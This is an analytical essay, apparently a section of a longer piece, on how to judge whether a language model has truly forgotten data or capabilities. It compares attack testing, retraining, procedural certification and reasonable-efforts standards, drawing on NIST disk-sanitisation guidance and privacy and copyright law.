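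Testing a model against a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence because an attacker can use methods that aren't on the list. The many-question tests of the Harry Potter model and the generative probes of RMU both came after the original researchers had reported success. NIST can specify state-of-the-art laboratory techniques because engineers have decades of experience with disks, but methods of attacking unlearned models change every few months. A developer who chooses the attacks also has an incentive to choose easy ones.

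### Never having trained on the data

A stricter view is that a model has forgotten something only if it never trained on it, so an existing model must be retrained without that data. The history of failed tests is the strongest argument for this view. No future attack can recover a trace of a document that the model never saw. This standard also fits complaints about consent. If someone objects that a company used their records without permission, Bogen and colleagues say that retraining without those records may be enough, even if the new model can still infer things about the person from data it was allowed to use.

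Retraining is expensive, and thousands of people may ask for deletion from the same model. A company could collect their requests and retrain periodically, but California's privacy law gives businesses only 45 days to respond to a request, extendable to 90. The company also has to find all the data. If someone wants their photographs removed, it isn't clear whether that includes family pictures or pictures with them in the background.

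These problems also affect retraining as evidence. A company accused of copying might train a model without the disputed work and show that it still produces the same output. Bogen and colleagues call this argument tempting but incorrect, because copies or adaptations of the work may remain in the data. A rights holder who shows that the output changed has a better argument but not a conclusive one, since randomness in training may have caused the change.

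### Certifying the procedure

Others would certify what the developer did instead of what the model retains. This approach has theoretical support from Thudi and colleagues' argument that weights alone can't prove a deletion, and it is practical because a regulator can check a procedure. NIST's draft recommends a certificate for each wiped device, recording the method, the tool and its version, and who checked the work. Nobody needs to search the disk afterwards for leftover files unless the organisation requires it.

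Certifying that a procedure was carried out works for disks because engineers already know which techniques work on which devices. The draft distinguishes verification, which establishes that the technique ran successfully, from validation, which establishes whether the data is gone. Someone can correctly apply a strong magnetic field to a solid-state drive and leave the data intact, because the drive doesn't store data magnetically. Similarly, a certified run of gradient ascent could leave the information in the model. Certification is convincing for retraining, where the link between the procedure and the result is clear, but for most other unlearning methods it would certify a procedure whose effectiveness is unknown.

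Bogen and colleagues suggest a looser standard, under which courts and regulators would ask whether a developer made reasonable best efforts and would not impose huge fines if the model still produced something similar to what the developer tried to remove. They expect removal techniques to remain imperfect for some time. The standard is fair to a careful developer, but it leaves open which efforts are reasonable when better methods exist and cost more.

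### Can a model unlearn a capability?

All four positions assume that someone can say what the model should forget, which some critics doubt for dangerous capabilities. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, prepared for the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, stated that unlearning could help remove capabilities useful for making weapons. Bogen and colleagues object that such capabilities often arise from harmless material. A student could derive formulas for toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry course, and removing all that chemistry would ruin the model for everyone else.

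The user's own knowledge also matters. Someone with a recipe for a toxic molecule might need the model only to explain one ordinary reaction, and no reasonable developer would delete that knowledge. A user can also restore deleted knowledge by putting it in the prompt, which Shumailov and colleagues call "ununlearning". Bogen and colleagues compare the hope for a model that can do everything except one bad thing to the old hope for a computer that can run every program except harmful ones.

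This objection is strong against promises that nobody will be able to misuse a model, but weaker against narrower claims. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use a biology paper that someone supplied, but an attacker would still have to find the paper. Whether filtering is worthwhile depends on how hard the paper is to find, which no test of the model can measure.

### What the disagreement depends on

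People who hold different positions often have different cases in mind. Someone thinking of a chatbot on a company's servers will find suppression more reasonable than someone thinking of an open-weight model. If the company later publishes the weights, the evidence that was good enough before is no longer sufficient, even though the model hasn't changed.

Regulators and researchers may also disagree about where the harm lies. If a company locked a model away so that nobody could ever query it, the model could no longer help anyone make a weapon. But a customer who objects to the company keeping their data would still have a complaint, and so, on the Munich court's reasoning, might the owner of a song. Output tests can address the worry about weapons, but the other two complaints are about what the company holds.

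The remaining disagreement is about who pays for mistakes. Suppose retraining would cost a company $2 million, and a false claim of forgetting would cause other people $50 million of harm. If the company had to pay for all of that harm, retraining would be cheaper whenever the chance that the claim was false exceeded 4%. If it expected only a $5 million fine, retraining would be cheaper only if that chance exceeded 40%. The company might therefore honestly consider the same test results good enough if it faced only the fine, but not if it had to pay for all the harm.

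The law already allocates this risk in different ways. The EDPB makes the company demonstrate that its model is anonymous, while in a US copyright case the rights holder must prove copying. A standard of reasonable efforts leaves some of the risk with the people whose information leaks, who may be least able to bear it. The ICO points out that revealing an address does far more harm to someone who has escaped an abusive partner than to most people. In its draft, NIST also tells owners to consider how long data will stay sensitive. If a model's weights are published, a claim that it has forgotten the data has to hold for that whole period, because anyone with a copy can keep trying new attacks.
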